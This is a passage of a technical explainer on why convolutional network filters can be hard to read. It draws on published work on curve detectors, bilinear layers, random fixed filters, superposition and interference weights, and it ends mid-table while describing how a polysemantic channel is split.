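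A Cambridge poster that replicates this work, *Stacked convolutional auto encoders*, describes much the same problem. Without extra constraints, the multi-layer models tended to either copy the input or output the same typical image for every input. The Cambridge group countered this by randomly setting 30% of the input pixels to 0 or 1. Adding a fully connected layer to the decoder improved the filters, and adding max pooling noticeably improved them again.

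Pooling does not always prevent delta filters, however. *Structured Sparse Convolutional Autoencoder* (2016) found some in ordinary convolutional autoencoders trained on MNIST, both with and without max pooling. A sparsity constraint across the feature maps reduced their number.

SENN's digit encoder has to reconstruct the image from only a few concept values, so copying pixels would not be enough. If it follows LeNet, it also has pooling. But its loss adds no noise to the input, and its sparsity term acts on the concepts, not on the channels in the convolutional layers. The autoencoder results suggest that input noise and channel sparsity could both make its filters easier to read. Adding noise would be easy to test because it requires no change to the architecture, and one could check its effect on accuracy at the same time.

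### Curves in a hidden layer

In hidden layers, people can read a slice only if its channels are labelled. The best-documented success there is a group of channels in InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues found that each channel responds to curves facing a particular way, and that together the channels cover all orientations. They get much of their input from channels in earlier layers that respond to simpler curves.

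The connection between an early curve channel and a later one is a 5×5 grid of weights. When both channels respond to curves of the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve of that orientation, surrounded by weights that are negative or close to zero. At each point along the curve, a short piece of curve running in the right direction therefore increases the later channel's activation. When the early channel responds to curves facing the opposite way, the weights along the curve are negative, so these pieces reduce the later channel's activation. For later channels with other orientations, the pattern of weights is rotated to match.

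The picture is convincing because a person building a curve detector out of smaller curve detectors would arrange the weights in much the same way. Olah and colleagues tested this by setting all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their understanding of the circuit. The result behaved much like the learned detector.

The researchers also had evidence that did not involve the weights. Generated images for these channels contained curves, and so did the real photographs that activated them most. When the researchers rotated such a photograph, the channel's response faded and the channel for the next orientation responded instead. The channels also responded as expected to artificial curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. The 5×5 grid therefore showed how the network built a curve detector that the researchers could already identify by other means, but it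 did not reveal the detector on its own.

The grids also simplify the network, because they show expanded weights that skip a bottleneck layer and so ignore one ReLU. The channels have many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues do not understand. They therefore accept that something other than a curve might occasionally activate these channels, though they expect such cases to be rare or weak.

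Curves are also particularly easy to check, because the input and output are both curves, at different sizes, and rotating one should rotate the other. InceptionV1 also has readable connections between more complex channels. Some channels respond to a dog's head together with its neck, and their weights for the head are positive only on the side where the head should be. But a grid of these weights shows just a blob to the left or right of centre, and a viewer couldn't recognise a dog in it without labels for the channels.

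Olah and colleagues also found channels for curves in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, which suggests that these channels are not a quirk of one model. They describe this evidence as anecdotal, and it covers what the channels respond to, not whether the same patterns of weights connect them in each network.

### The same few shapes in depthwise filters

Most hidden filters are hard to display because they have many slices. Depthwise convolution avoids this by giving each input channel its own single-slice filter and not adding the results together. A separate step then mixes the channels, using one weight per channel and no spatial pattern. Each depthwise filter can therefore be shown as one small picture, at any depth in the network.

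Babaiee and colleagues collected millions of such filters from trained networks and sorted them automatically by shape. As *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) recounts, they fell into a few classes that resemble Gaussian functions and their derivatives. A Gaussian is a round blob that fades outwards like a bell curve, and a filter of this shape blurs its input. The derivative measures how quickly the blob's brightness changes from left to right. On a 3×3 grid, with a Gaussian of width σ = 1, it looks like this:

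```
0.37  0  -0.37
0.61  0  -0.61
0.37  0  -0.37
```

This is the hand-made edge filter from the beginning with weaker corners. Taking the derivative again gives a filter for thin lines.

Long before anyone trained a deep network, mathematicians had derived these shapes, Gaussians and their derivatives, as a natural choice for the first step in processing an image. They started from general requirements on how that step should behave. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* tests how well the idealised shapes describe what networks learn. It replaces the learned depthwise filters in networks based on ConvNeXt, a photograph classifier, with filters calculated from the mathematical formulas. The networks performed almost as well as with the learned filters, so the details that the idealised filters leave out made little difference to performance.

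People can therefore recognise most of the filters in such a network, including those in its deep layers, but this helps very little with explaining a concept. If millions of filters come in only a few shapes, the filters behind two different concepts will usually have the same shapes. An edge filter in a late layer finds places where the values of its input channel change from left to right, and that channel may respond to fur, wheels or something people have no name for. The information that distinguishes concepts must lie largely in the mixing weights between the depthwise layers, which are long lists of numbers with no spatial arrangement to look at.

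### Bilinear layers

In the cases so far, researchers looked for readable weights in networks with an ordinary design. Researchers can also change the design to make the weights easier to analyse. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, remove the nonlinear step that makes expanded weights inexact. A bilinear unit computes two weighted sums and multiplies them, instead of applying ReLU to one weighted sum.

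Suppose that a unit has only two input pixels, *p* and *q*, and that its two sums are *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*. Its output is

$$(p+q)(p-q) = p^2 - q^2$$

The weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and looking at them doesn't make it obvious what the unit does. The right-hand side is much clearer: a bright *p* raises the output and a bright *q* lowers it, whatever the other pixel does. The same rewriting works for any number of pixels and for any weighted sum of bilinear units, such as the score for a digit. In general, the score becomes

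$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

Each $v_i$ is an eigenvector, a pattern with one weight per pixel, and $v_i \cdot x$ measures how well the image $x$ matches it. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ determines how much the match counts and whether it raises or lowers the score. In the example, the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with eigenvalues 1 and −1. The list of patterns is exactly equivalent to the original weights. Because the match is squared, a pattern and its negative have the same effect, so the sign of the weights in a picture has no meaning by itself.

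Pearce and colleagues trained a small network with one bilinear layer on MNIST and displayed the patterns for each digit. For the digit 5, the two strongest patterns that raise the score show its horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two show the bottom part. The patterns that lower the score are less intuitive. One appears to detect an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 should have a horizontal stroke. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, the patterns pick out edges such as the gap between trouser legs.

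Each digit has up to 512 patterns, too many to study, but keeping only a handful per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The strongest patterns were also similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical.

As in the denoising autoencoders, the readability of the patterns depended on noise. Without noise, the patterns concentrated on a few isolated pixels near the image border, and with more noise they looked more like digits. Weight decay again did not make the patterns clearer, though it reduced the number that mattered. The results from these two very different designs suggest that noisy inputs turn scattered weights into strokes.

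The messy patterns from training without noise still described the network accurately. Pearce and colleagues used them to make faint masks that covered only the outer edge of an image, where digits almost never have ink. Adding a mask made the network misclassify many digits. An explanation that showed only clean strokes would have missed this weakness, so a more readable picture is not necessarily more faithful to the network.

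Pearce and colleagues also tried the method on a puzzle with a known answer. Stephen Casper had set a challenge in which contestants had to examine a network and work out the hidden rule it had been trained to label digits by. An image counted as "true" if it closely resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or the same picture with bright and dark swapped. Earlier solvers had needed several methods, the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task, and its strongest pattern was that picture of a 1. They could not use the method on the original network because it was not bilinear.

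For a concept encoder, the same calculation could start from a concept instead of a digit. If the encoder consisted of one bilinear layer and a weighted sum, each concept would have its own short list of patterns that apply directly to pixels. This seems more promising than displaying 230 pictures, but it would require replacing the encoder. Pearce and colleagues used shallow image models without convolutions, which may require separate patterns for the same stroke at different positions. When they trained on digits shifted by up to seven pixels, the same patterns appeared several times at different positions. In deeper models, they had to use a dataset to find meaningful directions before they could decompose the weights. They also point out that a pattern is not guaranteed to have a single meaning.

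### Weight banding

A pattern in the weights can be obvious without depicting anything in the images. One example is weight banding, the horizontal stripes visible in three-colour pictures of the weights in a network's last layers. According to *Visualizing Weights*, the stripes appear in models that end with global average pooling, which replaces each of the final feature maps with its average. In one of InceptionV1's last layers, all eight channels shown had them.

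The horizontal stripes in these weights are more likely to come from the network's design than to show what the channels detect, since detecting such stripes would seem of little use just before the network decides between dogs, cars and hundreds of other things. When weights are similar within a row but differ between rows, a channel treats positions to the left and right alike but distinguishes higher positions from lower ones. Global average pooling discards all information about position, so the layers just before it are the last that can use height in the image. That might explain why their weights vary mainly from top to bottom, although the link with pooling doesn't prove it.

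A person looking at just one of these filters could not know this, and might reasonably conclude that the concept it feeds involves horizontal lines, perhaps a horizon or a set of blinds. Comparing the filter with others in the same layer would reveal the mistake, because a stripe that all the channels share cannot distinguish one concept from another.

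## Why can a filter look like noise when the concept is clear?

A concept can track something anyone would recognise, such as a corner at the top right of a digit, while the filters that feed it look like randomly coloured squares. This is the reverse of weight banding, which is a clear pattern that has little to do with the images. In the small examples below, the concept is clear by construction, so any confusion comes from how the filters are displayed.

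### A hidden slice depends on its input channel

Suppose a second-layer slice has two weights side by side, 1 and −1. The slice acts on the output of a first-layer channel, but a viewer will probably take it for an edge filter, which it would be if applied to pixels. Let *p*, *q* and *r* be three neighbouring pixels, and ignore ReLU for the moment.

If the first-layer filter averages two neighbouring pixels, the slice receives (*p* + *q*)/2 and (*q* + *r*)/2. The difference is (*p* − *r*)/2, which measures an edge. If the first-layer filter also has the weights 1 and −1, the slice receives *p* − *q* and *q* − *r*, and the difference is *p* − 2*q* + *r*. This is 0 for a row that brightens steadily, such as 1, 2, 3, and 2 for a dark pixel between two bright ones, such as 1, 0, 1, so the slice now measures a thin dark line, although its two coloured squares are the same.

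An even less informative slice has a single red square in the centre and white everywhere else. It passes on its input channel's activation unchanged. If that channel detects diagonal strokes, the output also detects them, although the picture shows only a dot.

*Visualizing Weights* lists this lack of context as one of three barriers to reading hidden weights, along with indirect connections between channels and the large number of weights. In a small encoder, the first-layer filters can serve as labels, as described earlier, so the dot can be read as "diagonal stroke, here".

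### The arrangement can lie in the readout

Even with perfectly readable filters, a display can leave out what makes a concept what it is. Suppose the last convolutional layer of an encoder has two channels, with these filters:

```
filter A        filter B
 1  1  1        1  0 -1
 0  0  0        1  0 -1
-1 -1 -1        1  0 -1
```

After ReLU, channel A is active along the lower edge of a bright horizontal stroke, and channel B along the right edge of a bright vertical stroke. Pooling shrinks each channel's feature map to 4×4 cells. One image has a stroke along the top and a stroke down the right side, like a squared-off 7. A second image has the same top stroke but a stroke down the left side, like the Greek letter Γ. For simplicity, let a cell be 1 where the channel is active and 0 elsewhere. Channel A then has four 1s in the top row for both images. Channel B has four 1s in the right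 column for the 7 and four in the left column for the Γ.

Two concepts read these channels. They use the same readout map for channel A and differ only in the map for channel B:

```
channel A,      channel B,      channel B,
both concepts   concept 1       concept 2
1 1 1 1         -1 0 0 1        1 0 0 -1
0 0 0 0         -1 0 0 1        1 0 0 -1
0 0 0 0         -1 0 0 1        1 0 0 -1
0 0 0 0         -1 0 0 1        1 0 0 -1
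```

For the 7, concept 1 has the value 4 + 4 = 8 and concept 2 has the value 4 − 4 = 0. For the Γ, the values are reversed. Concept 1 is easy to name as a top-right corner and concept 2 as a top-left corner, but someone looking only at the filters sees just a horizontal edge and a vertical edge for each.

Displaying the readout maps next to the filters solves this problem. This display is essential for SENN's digit encoder, because all the concepts share both convolutional layers. It does not help in networks that average each feature map before the readout. In this example, both channels would average 4/16 = 0.25 for both images, so no readout weights could distinguish the 7 from the Γ. Such a network has to detect the corner in an earlier layer, and filter slices that need labels then encode the arrangement.

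*Towards Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks Through Visualization and Systematic Simplification* (Linse, 2025) describes a small network whose readout has only two weights, 1 and −1. The network sorts 1,024 images of short dashes by whether each image has more horizontal or vertical dashes. One fixed filter has a row of 2s between two rows of −1s, and the other is the same filter turned on its side. The network applies ReLU, multiplies the first feature map by 1 and the second by −1, and adds up all the values to get a score. A horizontal dash five pixels long, with nothing near it, contributes 30 through the first filter and 6 through the second, so it raises the score by 24, while an equivalent vertical dash lowers it by 24.

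The score has the right sign for every image in the set. Swapping the 1 and the −1 turns "more horizontal" into "more vertical" without changing the filters. Linse calculates that an ordinary network with two layers of 3×3 filters would need 36 trainable weights for the same task.

Large networks also seem to differ more in how they combine filters than in the filters themselves. *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) collected 1.46 billion 3×3 filters, counting each slice as a filter, from 647 publicly available models covering 71 datasets and 11 kinds of task. After removing differences in scale, it compared how often each spatial pattern occurred. The mix of patterns was similar across most kinds of image. Medical images were an exception, which Gavrikov and Keuper attribute to layers full of unused filters. As the depthwise filters also suggested, shapes alone reveal little about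 what a network detects. However, the study compares whole collections of filters, so a few distinctive ones could still matter a great deal to a particular concept.

### Noisy filters can add up to a clear one

Neither of the first two filters below shows a recognisable pattern:

```
filter C         filter D         C minus D
 3 -1  2          2 -1  3          1  0 -1
-2  1  1         -3  1  2          1  0 -1
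 2 -2 -2          1 -2 -1          1  0 -1
```

Suppose the next layer subtracts D's feature map from C's, using weights of 1 and −1, with no nonlinear step in between. The result is exactly the feature map of the edge filter on the right. A concept based on this result therefore detects a clean edge, even though the displayed filters, C and D, look like noise.

To put this generally, write the filters of the first layer as the rows of a matrix $W_1$, and the weights with which the next layer combines them as a matrix $W_2$. For an image patch *x*, the output is $W_2W_1x$. Now take any matrix *A* that has an inverse:

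$$W_2W_1 = (W_2A^{-1})(AW_1)$$

The two sides are equal because $A^{-1}A$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. On the right-hand side, the first layer contains mixtures of the original filters and the second layer undoes the mixing. In the example, the original filters are the edge filter and D, and the second layer originally uses only the edge, so $W_2 = (1, 0)$. The matrices are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

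Multiplying by *A* replaces the edge filter with edge + D, which is C, and $W_2A^{-1}$ is (1, −1).

Both versions give the same output for every image, so they fit the labels equally well and training does not favour the readable one. If *A* is a rotation, weight decay does not favour it either, because the sum of the squared weights in each layer stays the same.

A 3×3 filter with one slice consists of nine numbers. If nine such filters are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then every 3×3 filter with one slice is a weighted sum of the nine, and the right weights can be found by solving nine linear equations with nine unknowns. Nine filters filled with random numbers are practically always independent, so a suitable mixture of pure noise can produce any edge, line or blob. A 3×3 filter with 16 slices, one for each input channel, has 144 weights, so it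 takes 144 independent filters to produce all others of that size.

The remedy is to display the expanded weights described earlier, which are the product $W_2W_1$ of the two layers. The matrix *A* cancels out, so the product is the same whichever version training found.

### What ReLU leaves of this freedom

With ReLU between the layers, most mixtures no longer cancel. Suppose on some patch the edge filter gives 3 and filter D gives −5. Filter C, their sum, gives −2. ReLU sets the outputs of C and D to 0, so their difference is 0, while ReLU would leave the edge filter's output at 3.

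*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) describes two changes to the weights that are always possible without altering the network's output. Permutation reorders the units in a hidden layer, and positive rescaling, shown earlier, makes a filter larger and its outgoing weights smaller to compensate. Neither can make an edge look like noise, because reordering only moves a filter to another place in the display and rescaling changes only its contrast.

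Whether any other changes leave the output exactly the same depends on the weights. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, studied fully connected networks with at least two inputs and at least two units in every hidden layer. They proved that every such design has an open set of weights for which only reordering and rescaling preserve the output. "Open" means that this remains true after any sufficiently small change to the weights. But they also constructed open sets of weights that can change continuously in other ways without affecting the output, even though the network needs all its units. Convolutional layers use the same weights at many positions, so the theorem does not automatically apply to them.

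The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) calls these further freedoms hidden symmetries. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives a small example of two networks that neither reordering nor rescaling can turn into each other:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

Both sides limit *x* to the range from 0 to 1, so *x* = 0.3 gives 0.3 and *x* = 2 gives 1. The left side is a network with two hidden layers and the right side has one, so their weights have little in common.

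In an encoder with ReLU after every convolution, we therefore can't assume that a noisy filter is just a scrambled edge filter. It may matter more in practice that two networks can classify images equally well while computing somewhat different functions, even if only one of them has readable filters.

### Networks that never learn their filters

The most direct test is to fix the filters at random values and train only the rest of the network. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, did this with a layer of random filters followed by square pooling, which squares a filter's responses in a small area and adds them up. They proved that even when the filter is pure noise, regular stripes activate the pooled unit most strongly, or very nearly so, among all inputs with the same total energy.

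The reason is that any filter is a sum of striped patterns with different widths and directions, and squaring favours the strongest of them. Suppose a random filter contains three striped patterns with strengths 1, 2 and 3. An input that divides its energy equally among the three produces (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. An input that puts all its energy into the strongest produces 9. Shifting the stripes makes no difference, so the unit also tolerates small movements. (The theorem requires that the strongest component is not uniform brightness.)

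Saxe and colleagues show six random 6×6 filters above the inputs that activate them most. The filters look like static, but the inputs are clean stripes. Plotting each filter's frequency spectrum would help here, because it shows the strength of each striped pattern in the filter and would peak at the stripes the unit prefers.

These units are also useful. On NORB, a collection of photographs of toys, a classifier trained on the output of random filters reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 96.1% for a related design with learned filters. The gap was wider on greyscale CIFAR10 images, where the best network with random filters reached 53.2% and the best trained one 59.5%. A classifier working directly on the pixels reached 28.2%. Training improved every design that Saxe and colleagues tested.

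Later networks depend even less on the contents of their filters, provided they can combine the filters' outputs. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze all filters larger than 1×1 at their random starting values. On CIFAR10, some standard networks with a 1×1 convolution after each larger one lost only 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, while others without this arrangement lost at least 16. A 1×1 convolution computes a weighted sum of channels at each position, so it can build an edge filter out of noise, as in C minus D.

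In those networks, ReLU and normalisation interfere with the mixing. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore built a version of ResNet-18, a photograph classifier, in which nothing comes between the random filters and the mixing step. They trained it on ImageNet, the collection of photographs that AlexNet learned from:

| Filters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| random, no added mixing | 37.9% |
| random, 1 per output channel, mixed | 61.3% |
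| random, 8 per output channel, mixed | 71.3% |
| random, 64 per output channel, mixed | 72.5% |
| learned, no added mixing | 72.6% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the last two are effectively equal. On CIFAR10, a smaller network with 128 random filters per output channel averaged 91.9% over four runs, compared with 91.6% for the ordinary network.

The filters of the best random network look like noise because they are random, but they look very different once the mixing weights are folded into them. Gavrikov and Keuper folded the weights into 9×9 filters in the first layer of the CIFAR10 network. The more random filters they mixed, the closer the results came to learned filters, though they never became as sharp. Large learned filters vary most near the centre, while mixtures of random filters vary equally everywhere.

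Linse ran the opposite experiment and gave the network filters that anyone can read. In this version of ResNet18, every layer applies the same nine edge and line filters to each channel, followed by ReLU and a learned 1×1 convolution. Training never changes the nine filters. Linse also tried nine random ones, and compared the accuracy on four collections of photographs:

| Filters | Flowers | Birds | Aircraft | Cars |
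|---|---|---|---|---|
| learned | 73.4% | 58.5% | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| 9 random, fixed | 78.8% | 60.3% | 74.6% | 79.8% |
| 9 edges and lines, fixed | 84.3% | 61.3% | 79.7% | 82.6% |

All three networks have the same number of trainable weights. Fixed filters probably do better here because the datasets are small and the restriction prevents overfitting. On ImageNet, the nine edge and line filters reached 67.6%, two points below learned filters. The accuracy of the random filters also varied considerably from one draw to the next.

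A smaller version of this network uses sixteen fixed edge and line filters. When Linse generated images that strongly activate its outputs, the image for "motorbike" had two wheels, a saddle and a handle, and the image for "face" had eyes and a nose. Both outputs depend on the same sixteen filters, which Linse chose before training, so no picture of those filters can show a wheel or a face. As with the depthwise filters, the outputs differ because of the mixing weights.

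The filters in a trained network matter because the other weights were trained to fit them. The idealised filters in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, described earlier, came close to learned ones (82.5% against 82.8% on ImageNet) when the researchers trained the other weights around them. When they put idealised filters into a finished network without retraining it, the best result was 65.7%. Explaining a particular concept therefore requires the network's actual filters and the weights that combine them, even if another network could do the same job with different ones.

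### Opposite cases can cancel

Multiplying layers together reveals a concept hidden by linear mixing, but it can also make a real influence disappear. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of an InceptionV1 channel that detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Its inputs include channels that each respond only when the fine texture is on one particular side.

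In simplified form, let *L* be the amount of fine texture on the left and *R* the amount on the right. One input channel computes ReLU(*L* − *R*), the other computes ReLU(*R* − *L*), and the boundary channel adds them. Expanded weights leave out ReLU, so they give (*L* − *R*) + (*R* − *L*) = 0 for every image:

| *L* | *R* | Boundary channel | Expanded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
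| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Fine texture has a strong effect on the channel, positive in some images and negative in others, yet the picture of the expanded weights is blank. The three-colour pictures described earlier can also obscure this channel, because the basic factorisation puts detectors for both directions into one group.

The same thing would happen to a concept for the outline of a digit. If *e* is the response of an edge filter, then ReLU(*e*) + ReLU(−*e*) is the strength of the edge whichever side is bright, and the expanded weights are again zero. Linse's results suggest that such pairs are useful. Adding the negative of each of the nine fixed filters improved accuracy by roughly one to two points on all four datasets, although it doubled the number of trainable weights. Expanded weights leave out the ReLU after the nine filters, and removing that ReLU from the network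 lowered accuracy on birds from 61.3% to 50.0%.

Comparing the sum of the path weights with the sum of their sizes can reveal cancellation. In the example, *L* reaches the boundary channel by two paths, with weights 1 and −1, so the first sum is 0 and the second is 2. If the second is much larger than the first, the picture is blank because the weights cancel. *Visualizing Weights* also suggests computing the gradient for individual images. Increasing *L* raises the output when *L* is 1 and *R* is 0, but lowers it when *L* is 0 and *R* is 1. Grouping the gradients from many images should therefore separate the two cases. The article leaves this for later work.

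A picture of the weights can also mislead because it leaves out the bias. Let *a* and *b* be 1 if a horizontal and a vertical stroke are present, and 0 otherwise. The unit ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) is active only if both strokes are present, so it detects a corner. The unit ReLU(*a* + *b*) has the same filter but no bias, and it responds to either stroke alone. Printing the bias next to the filter helps distinguish the two units, as does checking each unit's response to each stroke separately.

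### Some filters are unused or barely trained

Sometimes a filter looks like noise because it contributes almost nothing. The *CNN Filter DB* study calls three conditions degenerate. A filter is sparse if all nine of its weights are close to zero. A layer has low diversity if its filters are mostly scaled copies of a few patterns. A layer is random if each weight is unrelated to its neighbours, which Gavrikov and Keuper take as a sign of too little training.

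On average, 12% of the filters in a layer were sparse, but more than half of the layers had fewer than 1% sparse filters, and about a tenth had more than 50%.

To measure diversity, Gavrikov and Keuper split each layer's filters into nine basic patterns and calculated the share $a_i$ of the variation that each pattern accounts for. They then computed the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{9} a_i \log_{10} a_i$$

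*H* ranges from 0, when one pattern accounts for everything, to about 0.95, when all nine have equal shares, as expected for random filters. Its average fell from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones, so filters became more repetitive with depth.

Sparsity and repetition were both worse in networks that were too large for their task, which included all the handwriting models in the collection. SENN's digit encoder is much smaller, so it may have fewer idle filters.

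These statistics describe how filters look, but the experiments with fixed filters show that appearance is a poor guide to usefulness. The ConvNeXt network with only eight filter shapes is extremely repetitive, and the frozen filters in the 2023 experiments are random by definition, yet both work well. On the other hand, Gavrikov and Keuper cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which resetting entire trained layers to random values barely reduced accuracy. The way to tell a working filter from an idle one is to hold its channel at its average contribution and see whether the concept's values change on a set of images. Idle filters can then be left out of the display.

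Repeated filters need different treatment because each copy may contribute. Suppose one filter and its bias are exactly three times another's. After ReLU, its activations are also three times as large. If the concept's readout weights at some position are 0.5 for the smaller filter and −0.1 for the larger, the pair acts like the smaller filter alone with a weight of 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.2. Merging the copies this way shortens the display and shows their combined effect.

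A filter's random starting weights can also hide a real pattern that it learned in training. By default, the software library PyTorch draws each starting weight at random from the range $\pm 1/\sqrt{c k^2}$, where *c* is the number of input channels and *k* is the width of the filter. For a 5×5 filter with ten input channels, that is about ±0.063. Suppose three neighbouring weights start at −0.05, 0.04 and 0.06, and training changes them by 0.03, 0 and −0.03. They end at −0.02, 0.04 and 0.03, which does not look like an edge, although the changes form one. Someone who saved the starting weights could subtract them and display what training added, but the concept's values would still depend partly on the starting noise.

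## What if the concept itself is not one a person would recognise?

In the examples so far, the concept was easy to put into words and only the display was confusing. But a display that shows every weight correctly can still have no clear pattern if the concept responds to a mixture of things no person would group together. Colours, labels and expanded weights can't fix this, since there is no single pattern to find.

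### Three features in two units

One channel near the end of a ResNet-50 photograph classifier responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example of a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated things.

A common explanation for such units is superposition, the storing of more features than there are units, as overlapping combinations of units. Suppose a layer has two units but has to keep track of clocks, canoes and cauliflowers. Unit 1 could respond to clocks and cauliflowers, and unit 2 to canoes and cauliflowers. The next layer can then recover all three features from the unit activations $u_1$ and $u_2$:

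$$\begin{aligned}\text{clock} &= \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1-u_2)\\ \text{canoe} &= \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2-u_1)\\ \text{cauliflower} &= \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1+u_2-1)\end{aligned}$$

| In the image | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Clock score | Canoe score | Cauliflower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clock | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| canoe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cauliflower | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| clock and canoe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

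The scores are correct for any single object, but the network misclassifies a clock next to a canoe as a cauliflower. Few photographs contain both a clock and a canoe, so this error is rare, and the layer can store three features in two units. This is why superposition works best for features that rarely occur together.

The filter of unit 1 has to contain weights for both clocks and cauliflowers, so even a perfect picture of it is a blend. Similarly, the decoder of a SENN with five concepts has to use five numbers to rebuild ten digits in many widths, slants and handwriting styles. Some of those properties will probably have to share a number.

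### Large weights that do nothing

Superposition also makes weights harder to interpret. Multiplying the two layers of the example together, as one does for expanded weights, gives the weight from each feature to each score:

| | From clock | From canoe | From cauliflower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock score | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Canoe score | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cauliflower score | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The weight from clocks to the cauliflower score is as large as the weight from clocks to the clock score, but its effect depends on what else is in the image. If the image contains only a clock, the bias of −1 cancels this weight, and setting the weight to 0 would change nothing. If the image also contains a canoe, setting the weight to 0 would correct the mistake. Someone reading the table might miss this and conclude that the network treats clocks as evidence of cauliflowers.

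Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such by-products of superposition interference weights. These weights do not help the network and may harm it. They trained small artificial networks from two random seeds to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, the two kinds of weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. Olah and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary.

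*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a clear case in a trained network. The model predicts the next token, a short piece of text. To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", it has to predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any next token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other weights usually override this one, and whenever it affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

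Turner, Wu and Batson also estimated how much each weight affects the model's output. The effect of the "utions" weight was about a thousand times smaller than that of the most influential weights from "IN". Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest effects raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. Removing the weights smallest in magnitude instead raised the loss much more. Large weights can still be informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights pointed to Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters, as expected.

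These results come from toy models and a language model, not image classifiers. But they arise because many features pass through few units, which can also happen in a convolutional encoder. The brightest slice in a filter display may therefore be unimportant, which is another reason to rank slices by contribution rather than by their weights.

### How many channels does a named concept need?

Superposition can spread one concept over several channels, as well as put several concepts into one channel. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) measured both effects in AlexNet, using more than 60,000 images labelled for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects, object parts and scenes. For each concept, they compared the best single channel in a layer with a trained weighted combination of the layer's channels. The tasks included deciding whether the concept was in an image and marking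 where it was.

In the last convolutional layer, the combination of channels was at least as good as the best single channel at detecting 88% of concepts and at marking 76% of concepts. Many of the exceptions had very few training examples. Even for some simple colours, combinations did up to four times as well as single channels.

Fong and Vedaldi then limited the number of channels in each combination. Detection of most kinds of concept improved until the combination had about 50 channels, though scenes needed only about 15. For marking, the best number was 8 for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Showing only a concept's three highest-ranked channels could therefore omit much of what the network uses, even if the concept has an ordinary name.

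Channels were also often shared between concepts. In the first layer, about 15% were the best single channel for at least 20 concepts in the marking task. But a shared channel does not always mix unrelated things. One channel in the last layer was among the best for sheep, horses and cows, and it appeared to respond to the torso of a grazing animal, a recognisable feature that all three classes have in common.

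*Net2Vec* starts from a list of human concepts and looks for them in the network, so it cannot find a grouping that is missing from the list. Bíla and Farkaš, in *In Search of Meaning*, also looked for groupings in the network's activations. In a pilot study on a three-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, they tested whether a simple classifier could tell from one layer's activations whether a digit had a particular feature. They did this for four features chosen by people, and then for groups that a clustering algorithm had formed from the activations alone.

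The groups were easier to separate than the human features. This would be expected even if the network represented the human features well, because a clustering algorithm puts images with similar activations together, as Bíla and Farkaš acknowledge. The study doesn't show whether a person could describe the groups. Both kinds of classifier became more accurate towards the output, so the human features were easier to find in later layers.

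The classifiers use a method from *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022). In that paper, about 200 digits with a feature and 200 without it were enough to train one classifier. In the paper's own MNIST network, the regions for "loop" and "curvature" overlapped, which makes sense because a loop is curved. Some overlap is therefore normal, even between concepts that people choose.

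### Splitting a mixed channel

Hesse and colleagues look one layer earlier to tell a channel for grazing animals from one for clocks and cauliflowers. If a channel responds to two classes for the same reason, the same earlier channels should activate it in both cases. They average the contribution of every earlier channel for each class, then compare the two lists of averages. They count the channel as polysemantic if the cosine similarity of the lists is below 0.5, where 1 means the lists have the same pattern. The clock and cauliflower channel scored 0.47, just below this limit.

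They then split the channel without changing the network's output. Suppose it has three inputs, one that matters mainly for clocks, one that matters mainly for cauliflowers and one that matters for both:

| Input | Original weight | Clock copy | Cauliflower copy | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mainly clocks | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
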